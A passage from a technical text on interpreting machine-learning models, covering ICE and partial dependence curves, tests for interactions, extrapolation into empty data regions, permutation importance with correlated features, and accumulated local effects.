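These curves show where along the feature an interaction occurs. For the Boston homes, the slopes are close to zero below an age of about 60 and then spread in both directions. For $X_3$ in the simulation, they differ only between about −0.025 and 0.025, around the point where the effect of $X_2$ changes sign. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each value, which is easier to read than hundreds of overlapping lines. Tree models predict in steps, which have no useful slope, so the software smooths each curve first. The height and width of a peak therefore depend partly on the smoothing.

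If the feature of interest has no interactions, the model has the form $f(v, c) = g(v) + h(c)$. The ICE curves are then parallel and coincide once centred, and their derivative curves also coincide. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) tells clinical researchers to read parallel lines in an ICE plot as a sign of an additive effect, and diverging or crossing lines as a sign of interactions.

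Parallel curves for one feature don't rule out interactions among the others, since h can take any form. Whether the curves are parallel also depends on the scale of the prediction. A Poisson regression like the one in the bark-thickness example is additive for the logarithm of the expected count, so its curves are parallel on the log scale but diverge when the plot shows the counts themselves. Diverging curves from such a model show an interaction only on the count scale.

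### Picking the real plot out of a line-up

Flexible models can produce curves that aren't parallel even if the true relationship has no interactions. To judge whether the pattern in a plot is more than noise, Goldstein and colleagues adapted a visual test that works like a police line-up:

1. Fit a model of the form g(feature of interest) + h(other features) to the real data, and record its errors.
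2. Create artificial outcomes by adding randomly rearranged errors, or the same errors with random signs, to this model's predictions. The feature of interest has no interactions in the process that generates these outcomes.
3. Train the original kind of model on the artificial outcomes and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, insert the real plot at a random position, and ask someone to pick the one that looks different.

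If the true relationship has no interaction, a viewer who has not seen the real plot before has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, so a correct choice is significant at the 0.05 level.

In the depression trial, the real plot stands out clearly from the other 19. This is evidence that treatment interacts with another variable, although the test doesn't show that marital status is the cause.

The result for white wine is weaker. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 5,000 Portuguese wines to predict tasters' quality scores from 11 chemical measurements. The PD curve for pH rises in a straight line. The ICE curves of high-alcohol wines mostly rise too, but those of many low-alcohol wines fall before rising. Predicted scores change by as much as 40% of the range of scores between the lowest and the highest pH. In the line-up, however, the real plot is easy to confuse with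 at least one of the artificial ones, and Goldstein and colleagues call the evidence modest.

The wine data give weaker evidence of an interaction than the trial does, even though they have over thirty times as many rows and show larger differences relative to the range of the outcome. This is probably because this kind of network produces curved and diverging lines even when trained on additive data. How far the curves diverge is therefore a poor guide to whether an interaction is real.

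Picking the real plot out of 20 gives a p-value of 0.05 whether that plot is obvious or barely distinguishable. A larger line-up would separate the two cases but would require training more models.

### Crowded plots, invented interactions and missing data

ICE plots become hard to read with more than a few hundred rows. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, objects that overlapping lines can hide the interesting ones. Drawing a random sample of the curves, centring them and colouring them by a second feature all help. But colouring requires the analyst to guess which feature makes the curves differ, and a sample can miss a small group.

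A more serious objection is that the interaction may be an artifact of the model. This matters for claims about patients or wines, but not for an audit of the model. The line-up test is one way to address this, but it needs a human viewer, which is impractical for dozens of features.

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, offer an automatic check called PINT. It repeatedly shuffles the outcomes among the rows, retrains the model, and measures how much each feature's centred ICE curves differ from one another. It flags a feature if its curves differ more with the real outcomes than in 95% of the shuffled runs. In one simulation, the outcome depended on an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, while $x_3$ was a noisy copy of $x_2$ and $x_4$ was irrelevant. Using ICE curves, PINT flagged only $x_1$ and $x_2$.

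Shuffling the outcomes destroys the additive effects along with the interactions. The line-up test keeps the additive effects, so it compares the real data with a more relevant alternative. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that PINT can produce too many false positives when features depend strongly on each other and the model learns a false interaction more easily than the true effect.

Curves may also diverge only where there are no data. The data include no low-alcohol wines at the high pH where their curves turn up, and Goldstein and colleagues attribute the upturn to the network extending the trend from stronger wines. They also found that in a model of diabetes among 332 Pima Indians, the predicted risk rises especially steeply with skin thickness for some people, most of them young, but this too is an extrapolation.

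Their remedy is to put a dot on each curve at the row's own value. If the curves for low-alcohol wines have no dots at high pH, readers know to distrust the curves there. This works only if the colours separate the right groups, since otherwise dots from other kinds of wine fill the gap. Missing data is less of a problem for the treatment variable in the depression trial, because random assignment gave every kind of patient a chance of receiving either treatment. Switching a patient's treatment therefore doesn't create an implausible patient.

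### Grouping the curves

Splitting the rows into groups with similar curves reduces the clutter and can show which feature is responsible for the differences. The simplest way is to choose the groups in advance. *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) does this by dividing time windows into low, medium and high values of a second variable and averaging the curves within each group. This works if the analyst already suspects the right variable.

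Britton's program VINE searches for the groups. It clusters ICE curves with similar slopes, then finds the single yes-or-no rule, such as "not a working day", that best separates each cluster from the remaining rows. It merges two clusters if their rules use the same feature and direction and nearly the same threshold. For hourly bicycle rentals, VINE automatically found that the rush-hour peaks are much weaker on weekends and holidays. It also produced a group of spring rows with low predicted rentals from July to December. Spring doesn't occur in those months, so this group reflects extrapolation.

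Britton tested how well the curves reproduce a model's predictions. For each row, he read every feature's contribution off the relevant curve and added the contributions to the mean prediction. VINE's group curves did better than PD curves on all three data sets. They also did better than the rows' own ICE curves on two of them, which is surprising because an ICE curve is specific to its row. Britton suspects that averaging removes instabilities in the individual curves. Double counting may also make the ICE curves less accurate. If the model is $x_1 \cdot x_2$ and both features average zero, each feature's centred ICE curve contains the whole product, so adding the two gives twice the correct value.

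Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, criticise VINE because the analyst has to choose the number of clusters and the rules for different clusters can overlap. Their method, REPID, finds the groups and the rules in one step by growing a decision tree. It first subtracts from each ICE curve that curve's own mean over the grid, so that differences in height don't count. For a group of rows G and grid values $v_1, \dots, v_K$, it then measures how much the curves differ in shape:

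$$R(G) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in G} \Big(\text{ICE}^{c}_i(v_k) - \text{PD}^{c}_G(v_k)\Big)^2$$

The superscript c marks the centred curves, and $\text{PD}^c_G$ is their average within the group. REPID tries every feature and threshold and picks the split with the smallest total R over the two new groups.

Take four rows from the opening simulation and the grid −1, 0, 1 for $X_2$:

| Row | $X_1$ | $X_3$ | Slope for $X_2$ |
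| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.5 | −0.8 | −5 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.2 | −5 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.3 | +5 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.9 | +5 |

Before any split, the average curve is flat at zero. Each of the four curves is 5 away from it at v = −1 and again at v = 1, so R = 4 × (25 + 25) = 200. Three possible splits give:

| Split | Groups | Total R | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $X_3$ at 0 | A, B and C, D | 0 | 100% |
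| $X_3$ at 0.5 | A, B, C and D | 133.3 | 33% |
| $X_1$ at 0 | A, C and B, D | 200 | 0% |

REPID splits on $X_3$ at 0. In the second split, A, B and C have an average slope of −5/3, and the squared distances of their lines from the average line add up to 66.7 at each end of the grid. In the third, both groups still mix rising and falling lines, so that split achieves nothing.

In a harder simulation, $x_2$ interacted strongly with $x_3$ and more weakly with $x_1$. The first split used $x_3$ and removed 83.5% of R, and further splits on $x_1$ brought the total to 97.5%. For a model of real data on Titanic survival, REPID split the age curves by sex, class and fare, among other features. Predicted survival falls steeply between birth and early adulthood for men in the middle and lower classes, but age makes little difference for women in the higher classes. The splits removed only 64% of R,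 so the curves within the groups still differ considerably.

REPID finds separate groups for each feature of interest. GADGET, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues present in the same paper as PINT, adds up R over several features and looks for one set of groups for all of them. They tested it on a simulation much like the opening one, in which the slope for $X_1$ is 3 or −3 depending on the sign of $X_3$. One split at $X_3 = -0.003$ removed about 99% of the differences between the curves for $X_1$.

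Correlated features make the splits less reliable. Over 30 runs with a neural network, GADGET with ICE curves always split on $X_3$ first when the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_3$ was at most 0.7. At a correlation of 0.9, it did so in only 70% of the runs. The network's test error was no higher at 0.9, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

This result shows the limits of a proof in the REPID paper that correlation between the feature of interest and the others doesn't influence the splits. The proof concerns the formula for R, given a prediction function, but correlation can still affect the function the model learns because it leaves more of each ICE curve without data. When GADGET used accumulated local effects (covered in a later case) instead of ICE curves, it found the right feature in every run.

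### Turning the curves into sensitivity measures

With many features, analysts often want a number for each one before looking at any plots. A common measure of importance is the standard deviation of the PD curve along the feature, which is close to zero whenever opposite effects cancel. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, reverse the order. They calculate the standard deviation of each ICE curve first and then average over the rows:

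$$I_{\text{PD}} = \text{SD}_v\big[\text{PD}(v)\big], \qquad I_{\text{ICE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}_v\big[\text{ICE}_i(v)\big]$$

A standard deviation is never negative, so rising and falling curves can't cancel. Palar and colleagues applied both measures to the formula from the opening simulation, without noise or a trained model:

| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
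| $I_{\text{PD}}$ | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| $I_{\text{ICE}}$ | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| Spread of the rows' standard deviations | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.449 |

The PD measure ranks $X_1$ first, but the ICE measure ranks it last. The ICE values can be checked by hand. A line with slope 5 or −5 over values spread evenly from −1 to 1 has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.89$, close to the ICE value of 2.908 that Palar and colleagues obtained by sampling.

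Palar and colleagues propose the spread in the last row of the table as a sign of interactions, but it is zero for $X_2$, whose effect reverses between rows. This is because all of its curves are equally steep, and the standard deviation does not depend on their direction. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest correlating each ICE curve with the PD curve to detect reversals. The correlation is meaningless when the PD curve is flat, so they skip it for $X_2$ and $X_3$.

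Comparing the two importance measures is more informative. $I_{\text{ICE}}$ can't be smaller than $I_{\text{PD}}$, because the standard deviation of an average of curves is at most the average of their standard deviations. A large gap, as for $X_2$, means that effects partly cancel. Equal values don't always mean that there is no interaction, although Palar and colleagues read them that way. In the three-row example from the start, the ICE curves have slopes of 1, 2 and 3, and both measures equal 2 even though the model is a pure interaction. The interaction shows up in the spread, which is 1. The curves are guaranteed to have the same shape only when the two measures are equal and the spread is zero.

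The H-statistic, another measure of interaction, compares the PD surface for two features with the sum of their single PD curves and divides the difference by the variation of the surface. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, warn that it can be spuriously high when the surface is nearly flat, because the division magnifies small errors. They recommend leaving out the division. In the opening simulation, the H-statistic could be spuriously high for $X_1$ and $X_2$, which don't interact.

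$I_{\text{ICE}}$ has a related weakness when the model is noisy. Random wiggles in the ICE curves tend to cancel in the PD curve, but they all add to $I_{\text{ICE}}$, so an irrelevant feature can look important. Palar and colleagues require an R² above 0.95 on separate validation data before they interpret a fitted model this way, but the depression model reached only 0.40 on its own training data. For such a model, an analyst could also calculate the gap between the two measures in each of the line-up test's 19 artificial data sets and check whether the gap in the real data is larger.

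## An empty corner of the data: predictions where nothing was observed

Some of the ICE curves for wine and diabetes ran through regions without data. To see what a model does in such a region, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows from

$$Y = 10X_1^2 + \mathbf{1}[X_2 \ge 0] + \text{noise}$$

and left part of the space empty. Both features lie between −1 and 1, so their signs divide the possible values into four quadrants. About a third of the rows fall in each of three quadrants. The fourth, where both features are positive, has none.

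They then trained a random forest and drew its ICE curves for $X_1$. Every row with $X_2 \ge 0$ has a negative $X_1$, so the right half of its curve lies in the empty quadrant. These curves still rise there, roughly in proportion to $X_1^2$. A reader who saw only the lines would have no reason to trust these curves less than the others.

As in the wine plot, Goldstein and colleagues mark each row's own value with a dot, and they colour the curves by the sign of $X_2$. The curves for $X_2 \ge 0$ have dots only to the left of zero, which shows the gap. They knew which feature to colour by because they had made the gap themselves. With real data, an analyst has to search for the gap, which may involve three or more features at once.

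*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises clinical researchers to keep their interpretation within the bounds of the observed data. Checking the range of each feature separately isn't enough to ensure this. The point $X_1 = 0.9$, $X_2 = 0.5$ is within the observed range of both features, but no row is close to it.

### How models fill the gap

Training reduces a model's error on the training rows. Kronseder points out in *PDP and Correlated Features* that it includes no penalty for what the model does elsewhere. If the true outcome were zero whenever both features are positive, the 1,000 rows would be the same, and so would the forest and its curves.

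The predictions in the gap therefore depend on how the algorithm extends what it learned. For example, two trees can both fit the observed rows well but predict different values in the gap. One splits on $X_1$ first. Its branch for $X_1$ near 0.9 contains only rows with a negative $X_2$, so it predicts about $10 \cdot 0.9^2 = 8.1$ whatever $X_2$ is. The other splits on $X_2$ at zero first. Its branch for $X_2 \ge 0$ contains only rows with a negative $X_1$, so for a query at $X_1 = 0.9$ it uses the rows whose $X_1$ is closest to zero and predicts about 1.

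| Way of filling the empty quadrant | Prediction at $X_1 = 0.9$, $X_2 = 0.5$ | PD at $X_1 = 0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The simulation's own formula | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Tree that splits on $X_1$ first | about 8.1 | about 8.1 |
| Tree that splits on $X_2$ first | about 1 | about 5.7 |

The PD values differ because a third of the background rows have $X_2 \ge 0$, and at any positive $X_1$ their predictions come from the empty quadrant. A forest averages many trees, so if it contains both kinds, its curves rise in the gap but less steeply than the formula's.

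A linear model extends its formula into the empty corner. With $X_1^2$ and the step in $X_2$ as terms, it would predict 9.1, but only because the analyst had supplied the right terms. A plain linear regression on the two features would predict about 2.6. It would also fit the observed rows badly, so checking its accuracy would give some warning here.

Neural networks are less predictable. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, simulated 200 rows in which the outcome is $x_1$ plus a little noise. A second feature, $x_2$, does not affect the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, which leaves two corners of the square nearly empty. They trained 100 networks with 20 hidden nodes each. The predictions varied far more from one network to the next in the empty corners than near the data, so the part of a single network's curve that lies away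 from the data is largely due to chance. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the cause is the same as for high-degree polynomials, which oscillate wildly outside the range of their data.

Forests trained on the same kind of data made a more systematic error. Near the data, their predictions depended only on $x_1$, as they should. In the empty corners they also depended on $x_2$, which made an irrelevant feature seem to matter. Each tree's prediction there is an average of outcomes from one end of the diagonal or the other. At $x_1 = 0.95$ and $x_2 = 0.05$ the correct prediction is 0.95, but a tree that groups this point with the rows of low $x_2$ predicts something close to 0.05.

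Kronseder shows how removing a region of simulated data can distort PD curves. The two features were independent until she removed every row in which both lay between 0 and 1.5. Before the removal, the PD curves of a random forest and a support vector machine (a model that predicts from similarity to selected training rows) followed the true effects well. Afterwards they deviated visibly, especially for the feature with a nonlinear effect. When she repeated this with strongly correlated features, both models' curves were far from the true effects. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an extreme case in which predictions rebuilt from a support vector machine's PD curves were far worse than predicting the model's mean.

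### What shuffling one column does

Hooker and colleagues were not the first to notice the problem. Their review cites reports from 2007 onwards that importance scores for random forests favour correlated features. Those scores usually come from permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the prediction error grows:

$$\text{VI}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{(j)})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

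Here L is the error of a single prediction, such as the squared difference, and $x_i^{(j)}$ is row i with a shuffled value of feature j. Shuffling replaces each row's value of feature j with one from another row and keeps the other features, so, like PD, it creates points where no data was observed.

To measure the effect, Hooker and colleagues used a formula with known coefficients:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}$$

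All ten features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They are independent, except that $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 in one version of the data. In each of 50 simulations, Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 rows and ranked the features by permutation importance.

When all features were independent, the three models ranked them in the order of their coefficients. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked them above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient. Both models often ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_9$ too, although its coefficient is 20% larger. An analyst who kept only the top features could discard a stronger one in favour of two that largely duplicate each other.

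The linear regression kept the correct order. Hooker and Mentch, who had already proved that the model's PD and ICE curves have the coefficient as their slope, also give its expected importance under squared error:

$$\frac{E[\text{VI}_j]}{N} = 2\,\hat\beta_j^2\, s_j^2$$

Here $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient and $s_j^2$ is the variance of feature j over the N rows. The expression doesn't include the correlation between features. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so its importance per row is $\hat\beta_j^2/6$, which is 0.167 for a coefficient of 1 and 0.24 for a coefficient of 1.2.

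The linear model does well here partly because the true relationship is linear everywhere, including the empty corners. It also needs each feature to vary somewhat independently of the others. In Kronseder's simulations, linear PD curves had the right slope at a correlation of 0.9. When one feature was an exact copy of another, the curve for the first showed the combined effect of both, and the curve for the second failed completely.

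Hooker and colleagues give a second reason for the inflated scores in the forest. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together, their sum varies nearly twice as much as when they are independent, so trees split on the pair more often.

More data reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. In another test, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. Counting from the least important feature, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_8$ should then share ranks 3 to 5, averaging 4. Weak correlations inflated the ranks of $x_1$ and $x_2$ only in small samples. With strong correlations, their ranks came down as the sample grew but never fell below 5.

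At a correlation of 0.9, the networks' PD curves also varied more between simulations, and their ICE curves strayed far from the true line. Forest curves normally flatten near the ends of a feature's range, but this flattening seemed weaker for the correlated pair, so $x_1$ could look steeper than $x_3$ despite having the same coefficient.

### A replication, and a linear model that fails

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature test with 2,000 rows and 50 simulations. The forest again exaggerated the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at a correlation of 0.9, but the neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. This network predicted new rows almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.99, and may have learned something close to the true linear formula. Networks vary widely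 in their predictions where there is no data, so neither result can be assumed to hold for another network.

Borgonovo and colleagues still consider the network's score for $x_1$ too high, because they want to estimate a different quantity. They redraw $x_1$ from its conditional distribution given the other features, so it varies little when $x_2$ is fixed, and its true importance falls from 0.167 to 0.033. Hooker and colleagues separate this choice of quantity from the error in estimating it. For the known formula, 0.167 is the correct importance when $x_1$ moves freely, and 0.033 is correct for what $x_1$ adds once $x_2$ is known. A forest that ranks $x_1$ above $x_9$ is wrong by either measure.

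The 2026 paper also shows that linear models aren't always safe. Borgonovo and colleagues predicted Boston home values from 13 features, using a linear regression with a product term for every pair of features. Its test R² was 0.92, compared with 0.85 for a neural network and 0.80 for a random forest. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220. The variance of the home values is 84, so with that column shuffled, the model did much worse than if it had predicted the average for every home. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the increase dropped to 0.72.

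The product terms explain the difference. Away from the data, a product of two features can become very large, and nothing keeps the prediction in a sensible range. While computing Shapley values for one home worth \$8,800, Borgonovo and colleagues found predictions as low as minus one million dollars. The forest was much less affected, since it averages observed outcomes and can't predict a value outside their range. But the forest had been the worst of the three models in the ten-feature test, so an analyst can't judge from the type of model alone whether to trust the off-data part of a curve.

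### When off-data predictions matter

Goldstein and colleagues don't treat the rising curves in the empty quadrant as a mistake. They think whether the curves are desirable depends on what the model is used for, and that looking at them can help an analyst choose between algorithms. This answers much of the criticism above well, at least for an audit of a model that will receive such inputs. A bank that enters a new market will receive applications unlike those in its training data, and it should know in advance how its model responds. Hooker and colleagues set audits aside and direct their argument at people who use the model to learn about the world.

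An example from Kronseder shows why ICE curves suit this purpose better than PD. She invents a function that predicts the size of a potato by adding the soil and water it receives. If the two are badly out of proportion, the plant dies and the function returns zero. All the farmers in her data know how to grow potatoes, so no row has this outcome. The zeros are correct, and a beginner would benefit from knowing about them. An ICE curve for water clearly shows the drop to zero. The PD curve averages the dead plants with the healthy ones, so it describes neither the experienced farmer nor the beginner.

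Varying one input alone is less informative when it creates combinations that can't occur. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) discusses models that infer the composition of an atmosphere from its spectrum. A very high reading at a wavelength of 4.3 micrometres occurs only when carbon dioxide dominates, and then the readings at 4.2 and 4.4 are high too. Raising only the 4.3 reading produces a spectrum that no atmosphere has. The resulting curve might help someone who is worried about a faulty detector, but it doesn't show how the model responds to more carbon dioxide.

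Because off-data predictions barely affect measured accuracy, a developer can also set them deliberately, so an auditor shouldn't assume that they are accidental.

### Detecting off-data points

Dots on the curves work for one or two features. For random forests, Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test that doesn't need a plot. A tree bases each prediction on the training rows in one leaf. If those rows are far from the point in question, the tree is extrapolating. For a point x, they calculate the average distance to all such rows over the whole forest:

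$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_t \sum_{\ell \in L_t(x)} d(x, x_\ell)}{\sum_t |L_t(x)|}$$

Here $L_t(x)$ is the set of training rows that share a leaf with x in tree t, and d is the distance between two points. Even an independent feature gives distances above zero, so the test needs a baseline. Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers before training and compare the distances after shuffling each real feature with those after shuffling the random column.

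In simulations with 500 rows and eight features, two of them with a correlation of 0.75, the p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002. For the independent features, the median p-value was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two features that lay on a circle and had no correlation, which a table of correlations would not have shown. At a correlation of 0.25, the p-values were mostly between about 0.3 and 0.8, and the importance scores were only slightly inflated.

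Foote and Krizanc designed the test for permutation importance, but one could calculate the same distance at every point of an ICE curve to show where the curve leaves the data. The main limitation is that with many features, all points are about equally far apart. The test stopped working in simulations with at most 250 features and 150 rows, and gene data can have 12,600 features for 136 patients. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the features into a few summary variables, but the results then describe those variables instead of single genes.

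### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to draw each ICE curve only over the range that the data support for that row. Hooker and colleagues draw the supported range as a solid line and the rest as a broken line. They could calculate the range exactly because they had simulated the features. With real data, an analyst has to estimate which values of one feature are plausible given all the others, which is hard when there are many features.

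Hooker and colleagues warn that averaging only the supported parts can be strongly misleading. In the empty-quadrant simulation, when $X_1$ is set to a negative value $v$, every row is supported and a third of them have $X_2 \ge 0$, so the average is $10v^2 + 1/3$. When $v$ is positive, only the rows with a negative $X_2$ remain, and the average is $10v^2$. The curve drops by $1/3$ at zero because the set of rows being averaged changes, although $X_1$ has no such effect.

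Drawing the other features from their conditional distribution has the same flaw. Half of the rows with a negative $X_1$ have $X_2 \ge 0$, but none of the rows with a positive $X_1$ do, so the conditional average (the M plot from the first case) drops by a half at $X_1 = 0$. *NObSP* (2026) raises the same objection to conditional averages. This matters less for importance scores, where an analyst may well want to know what a feature adds to the others.

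Conditional redrawing also requires a model of how the features depend on each other. Foote and Krizanc report that one established method for forests works for up to about 500 rows but becomes too slow for large data sets. Borgonovo and colleagues offer a more general procedure:

1. Convert every feature to a normal distribution by matching quantiles.
2. Predict the feature of interest from the others, and record the errors.
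3. Shuffle the errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new values stay within the observed range of the feature. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new values follow the original joint distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence, that is, if the converted features are jointly normal. An L-shaped data set like the one with the empty quadrant violates this condition. Rows with a negative $X_2$ have a wide spread of $X_1$, and moving their large errors to rows with a positive $X_2$ would put some points back into the empty quadrant.

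A different approach is to retrain the model without the feature, or with its column shuffled, and compare the accuracy of the two models. Neither model then has to predict far from its own training data. Hooker and colleagues tried this on the hourly bicycle data, with a forest and 14 features. Temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after the shuffle, probably because the felt temperature carries almost the same information. This result doesn't show that warmth is unimportant to cyclists, and removing both temperatures together would be a better test.

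Retraining the model for each feature takes time and yields a score instead of a curve. It can also make irrelevant features look important. Hooker and colleagues added features that contributed nothing beyond the original ten but were correlated with them. In a test based on shuffling and retraining, these features came out significant far more often than the intended 5% of the time. When they instead drew the replacement values from the true conditional distribution and retrained, the rate was close to 5%. They regard this combination as the gold standard for importance scores, but in practice the conditional distribution has to be estimated.

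An analyst who wants a curve can retrain the model with only one feature from a correlated group. Kronseder did this for daily bicycle rentals, using three kinds of model and two temperature features. The partial dependence curves were much the same with either temperature feature alone, but each feature showed a weaker effect when the model included both. The curve from the smaller model describes the effect of warmth as a whole, but it doesn't describe the larger model, which may be the one in use.

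Hooker and colleagues also discuss approximating the model by a sum $f_1(x_1) + f_{-1}(x_{-1})$, where $x_{-1}$ stands for all the other features. The approximation minimises

$$\int \big(f(x) - f_1(x_1) - f_{-1}(x_{-1})\big)^2 \, p(x)\, dx$$

The density p(x) gives almost no weight to points far from the data, so they hardly affect the curve $f_1$. But the analyst has to estimate both the density and a function of all the remaining features, which becomes difficult when there are many of them.

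Accumulated local effects (ALE), which move each row only to the two ends of a short interval around its own value, need neither. But ALE doesn't eliminate extrapolation. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes ALE as conditioned strictly on the observed data, while Borgonovo and colleagues list it among the methods that suffer from extrapolation. If one interval runs from −0.1 to 0.1, a row with $X_1 = -0.02$ and $X_2 = 0.5$ produces a query at $X_1 = 0.1$, just inside the empty quadrant. PD would query the same row at values up to $X_1 = 1$, however, and Borgonovo and colleagues also note that ALE's new points stay close to the original data.

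Their numerical evidence against ALE is less convincing because it uses an importance score that averages half the squared change in the prediction across each interval. For a linear effect with slope β and K equal intervals between 0 and 1, this score is $\beta^2/(2K^2)$, so it shrinks as the grid becomes finer, even if the model is perfect everywhere. A score far from the true importance therefore does not prove extrapolation. Narrower intervals keep ALE closer to the data but leave fewer rows in each interval to average.

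## Two inputs that rise together: averaging small changes instead of whole predictions

Apley, who introduced accumulated local effects (ALE), compared them with PD and M plots on 200 simulated rows. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ ran from about 0 to 1 and stayed close to each other, with random deviations of about 0.05 in each. The outcome was exactly $Y = x_1 + x_2^2$, so an accurate curve is a straight line for $x_1$ and a parabola for $x_2$.

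He first trained a regression tree with 100 leaves, choosing the size by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). The ALE curves followed the line and the parabola closely. At the low end, the PD curve for $x_1$ was much too high and the one for $x_2$ much too low. The two M plots nearly coincided, although the true effects have different shapes.

The PD errors come from how the tree splits the data. At $x_1 = 0.2$, PD includes points with $x_2$ near 0.9, where the correct prediction is 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. A split on $x_2$ groups these points with training rows that have high $x_2$ and also have $x_1$ near 0.9, so the tree predicts about 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. In the opposite corner, at $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, the correct value is 0.94, but the same kind of split gives about 0.24. Splits on $x_1$ would have caused errors in the other direction, so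 splits on $x_2$ must have dominated in both corners. If the tree had split only on $x_2$, the PD curve for $x_1$ would be flat and the one for $x_2$ would contain both effects.

Apley then added noise to the outcome and replaced the tree with a neural network with ten hidden nodes. He repeated this experiment 50 times with new data. The ALE curves were close to the true effects in every run, while many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. In cross-validation, the networks explained 96.5% to 97.5% of the variation in the outcome, about as much as the true formula would (about 97.2%), so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

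### Why M plots mix the effects

An M plot for $x_1$ averages $x_1 + x_2^2$ over rows in which $x_2$ is close to $x_1$, so it shows roughly $x_1 + x_1^2$. The M plot for $x_2$ shows roughly $x_2 + x_2^2$, which is the same curve.

Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias. Suppose the model is $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, and $x_2$ rises by $b$ on average for each unit increase in $x_1$. The M plot for $x_1$ then has slope $\beta_1 + \beta_2 b$, the same slope as a regression that leaves out $x_2$. If $\beta_1$ is zero, the model ignores $x_1$, but the M plot still has slope $\beta_2 b$.

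Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, extend this to any smooth model. They assume that each other feature $x_k$ is a function $m_k(x_1)$ plus independent noise. As $x_1$ increases along the data, the prediction changes directly and also through the other features:

$$\frac{df}{dx_1} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} + \sum_{k \neq 1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\, m_k'(x_1)$$

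Averaging this total over the rows at each value of $x_1$ and adding up the averages along $x_1$ gives the M plot, apart from a constant. Doing the same with only the first term gives ALE. Liu and colleagues call the remaining terms accumulated cross effects and suggest plotting them separately, which shows how much each correlated feature contributes to the M plot. In Apley's example, the direct part is $x_1$ and the cross effect of $x_2$ is about $x_1^2$.

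### How ALE is calculated

Write C for the other features and $v_0$ for a value just below the lowest one observed. The definition of ALE for a smooth model is

$$\text{ALE}(v) = \int_{v_0}^{v} E\left[\frac{\partial f(z, C)}{\partial z} \,\middle|\, x_1 = z\right] dz - \text{constant}$$

Like the M plot, ALE uses the conditional distribution of the other features, but it averages slopes instead of predictions. In practice, software replaces the slopes with small differences, so the method also works for trees:

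1. Divide the range of the feature of interest into K intervals with ends $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$. Apley places the ends at quantiles, so that each interval contains about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, predict with the feature at the upper end and again at the lower end, and subtract. Leave the row's other features unchanged.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
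4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its mean over the rows is zero.

If interval k contains $n_k$ rows and v lies in interval k(v), the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{ALE}}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in \text{interval } k} \big[f(z_k, c_i) - f(z_{k-1}, c_i)\big] - \text{constant}$$

The subtraction in step 2 is what removes the effect of $x_2$. For a row in Apley's example, a perfect model gives

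$$(z_k + x_2^2) - (z_{k-1} + x_2^2) = z_k - z_{k-1}$$

so $x_2$ drops out before any averaging takes place. An M plot averages first, and by then each part of the curve reflects different values of $x_2$.

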